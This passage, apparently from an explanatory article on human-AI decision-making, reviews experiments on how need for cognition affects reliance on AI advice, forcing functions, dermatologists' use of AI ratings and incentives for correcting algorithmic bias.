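Buçinca and colleagues give no significance test for this difference, and they looked at the clicks only after their program had treated an optional button and no help as nearly interchangeable for the low group. But chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if each person had either always or never clicked, which would make the data least informative, a gap of 31 percentage points between two roughly equal groups totaling 142 people would be about four times its standard error.

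The type of help the AI gave may explain the contrast with Shaw and Nave. ChatGPT's answer solves the puzzle, so consulting it removes the part that some people enjoy. The exercise AI also offered facts to think about, such as that swimming suits people with osteoporosis because it is low-impact. Someone who doesn't know that fact can't work it out by thinking harder. Buçinca and colleagues cite consistent evidence from other fields that people high in need for cognition look for more information and process it more deeply.

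The tasks also differed in how people could save effort. In the exercise task, someone who wanted to finish quickly could ignore the button, pick one of the two sets and be right about half the time. The puzzles required a number, and someone without one in mind could get it from the chatbot. Wanting to save effort could therefore lead people to skip the AI in the exercise task but consult the chatbot for the puzzles.

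Participants in the exercise study had also heard that the AI was still under development and prone to error. That might have discouraged some people from using it and made others curious to check it. An experiment could separate these explanations by using one task and varying what the button reveals. If the type of help matters, people high in need for cognition should click more often than others for relevant facts but less often for an answer alone.

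### Who benefits from being made to think

The 2021 experiment on replacing ingredients in meals has the most detailed results by need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues analysed people with high and low need for cognition separately because they worried that forcing functions might mainly help people who already liked thinking. The table covers the meals where the AI was wrong.

| Result | High group, simple explanations | High group, forcing | Low group, simple explanations | Low group, forcing |
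|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Got the ingredient and its replacement right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

With simple explanations, people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy thinking, followed the AI's mistake much more often than the others did, although the simple prediction is that they would follow it less. People with a low need for cognition were still no better at finding the right ingredient, since they made more mistakes of their own. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would therefore wrongly conclude that need for cognition makes people gullible.

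The low group also made less use of the AI when it was right. The averages across all meals imply that, with simple explanations, the high group picked the right ingredient about 85 percent of the time when the AI had identified it, and the low group about 57 percent. People low in the trait seem to have paid less attention to the whole task, including the AI's advice, which would also explain why they so rarely clicked the button in the exercise task. Even accepting an algorithm's output takes a little effort, because a person still has to read it.

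Forcing functions raised the rate of finding the ingredient by 21 percentage points among people high in need for cognition and by 17 among people low in it. Only the high group improved significantly on the full decision, which also required choosing the best replacement. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing functions benefited people high in need for cognition more.

That conclusion is less certain than it looks. On the full decision, forcing added 9 points in the group high in need for cognition and about 3 in the low group. Only one of these changes is statistically significant, but that does not establish that the two differ. Judging by the published standard errors, the 6-point gap is only about one and a half times its own standard error. The figures rest on 357 decisions by the high group and 306 by the low group, in which few people got everything right.

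The difference is still plausible. Noticing that the AI has missed an ingredient is enough to get the first part right. Finding the best replacement means comparing about ten options without useful advice, which is harder and less pleasant for someone who dislikes effort. By the figures in the table, people in the high group who found the right ingredient then chose the best replacement about 38 percent of the time, compared with about 23 percent in the low group.

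People high in need for cognition also reacted worse to forcing. On five-point scales, they trusted the AI less with forcing than with simple explanations (3.56 against 3.89), liked using it less (3.44 against 3.75) and found it more complex. The low group's ratings did not change significantly. The high group may again have trusted the AI less because they caught its mistakes, or they may have resented an obstacle to thinking they would have done anyway.

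### Dermatologists who mostly ignored the AI

All of these participants were students or members of the public. Küper and colleagues studied 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years of experience. Each judged 24 images of skin lesions by setting a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant". They then saw an AI's rating and could move the slider. The researchers told them that the AI was 80 percent accurate and had it rate five of the images wrongly.

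Küper and colleagues expected need for cognition to increase reliance, partly because Waggoner and Kennedy had found that people high in the trait were more likely to follow expert advice. But need for cognition had no detectable effect on how far the dermatologists moved towards the AI's rating (p = 0.60) or how much they trusted it (p = 0.50).

One explanation is that the dermatologists relied on the AI so little that need for cognition couldn't reduce their reliance much further. Their average weight of advice was about 0.1. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10 percent. They kept a correct first answer 86 percent of the time when the AI was wrong.

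The estimate is fairly precise, though. Each extra point on the five-point need for cognition scale went with a 0.01 increase in the weight of advice, and the p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.05. Each extra point of trust in the system went with a 0.05 increase in that weight. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less.

Küper and colleagues suggest that the AI gave people too little to think about because it supplied a rating without reasons. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, since a doctor who wanted to think harder had no arguments to weigh and could only look at the image again. The need for cognition scale may also be poor at distinguishing among specialists, who have all chosen work that involves difficult thinking.

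### Paying people to find bias

These experiments concern errors in general, but Li and Fan studied algorithmic bias in *Bias in Algorithm‐Assisted Decision‐Making*. They reasoned from the elaboration likelihood model that people would examine an algorithm's predictions more closely if they had a motive to, so they rewarded participants for identifying and correcting biased predictions. In the first of two experiments with real-world data, the reward reduced bias compared with a control group without reducing accuracy.

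This combination is harder to achieve than it may seem. In the opening example, the skewed program labels 66 of the 100 people in group A high-risk and 66 people in group B low-risk. In each group, 48 of those 66 labels are correct. Suppose someone knows the direction of the bias but can't tell which labels are wrong, so they randomly choose 11 high-risk labels in group A and 11 low-risk labels in group B to change.

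| Labels | False alarms in A | Misses in A | False alarms in B | Misses in B | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 18 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 160 of 200 |
| After random changes | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 150 of 200 |

The gap in false-alarm rates falls from 32 percentage points to 10, but accuracy falls from 80 to 75 percent, because most of the changed labels had been correct. To reduce bias without this loss, a person has to pick out labels that are more likely to be wrong. Li and Fan's participants may have done so, or they may have lost some accuracy, but too little for the experiment to detect.

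In their second experiment, Li and Fan compared a reward for correcting bias with a reward for accuracy. Both give people a reason to think, but only the bias reward directs their thinking to bias. Its advantage depended on need for cognition, and people high in the trait reduced bias more.

General effort therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Both programs are right 80 percent of the time, so someone rewarded for accuracy has no reason to prefer the even one to the skewed one, and can examine every case carefully without comparing groups. The bias reward gives people a reason to compare groups, and those who enjoy thinking may then do so more thoroughly.

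Payment worked better on people who already like to think, even though they have less need of an outside motive. This may be because money can make someone willing to look for bias without making the search any easier or more familiar. Participants also learned from the reward that there was bias to find, so the experiments show that people can correct bias when prompted to look for it, but not that people high in need for cognition would notice it unprompted.

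### A trait that may stand in for others

People high in need for cognition differ from others in more than how much they enjoy thinking. In the meal experiment, with AI help, they chose the right ingredient 67 percent of the time across all meals, compared with 44 percent for the low group. Any advantage in spotting the AI's mistakes could come from knowledge, practice or diligence. Researchers cannot assign people a personality, so they have to measure these other differences and allow for them. Shaw and Nave measured intelligence and trust, but not how conscientiously people work through an online task.

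Some dispositions towards careful thought may not be protective. Ghosh and colleagues measured actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, in their experiment on AI-generated plans and drafts. People who scored higher were less accurate at judging whether the work contained errors (odds ratio 0.72). They may have been too willing to see merit in a flawed plan or to imagine flaws in a sound one.

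If forcing functions do help people high in need for cognition more, they could widen the gap between those who already do well with an AI and those who don't, which Buçinca and colleagues call an intervention-generated inequality. In 2021 they suggested stricter measures for people low in the trait, who had not seemed to mind being forced to think.

Their 2026 experiments tested choosing the type of help separately for people with low and high need for cognition. To promote learning, their program gave the low group more explanations without recommendations and more optional help. In the first experiment, the low group learned more with this policy than with the one designed for accuracy, while the high group learned about equally with either. In the second, larger experiment, the policy's advantage for the low group disappeared.

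The policy designed for accuracy, which mainly withheld the AI's wrong answers, helped people both high and low in need for cognition, so its success didn't depend on whether people enjoyed thinking. The high group outperformed the AI in the first experiment, and the low group did in the second.
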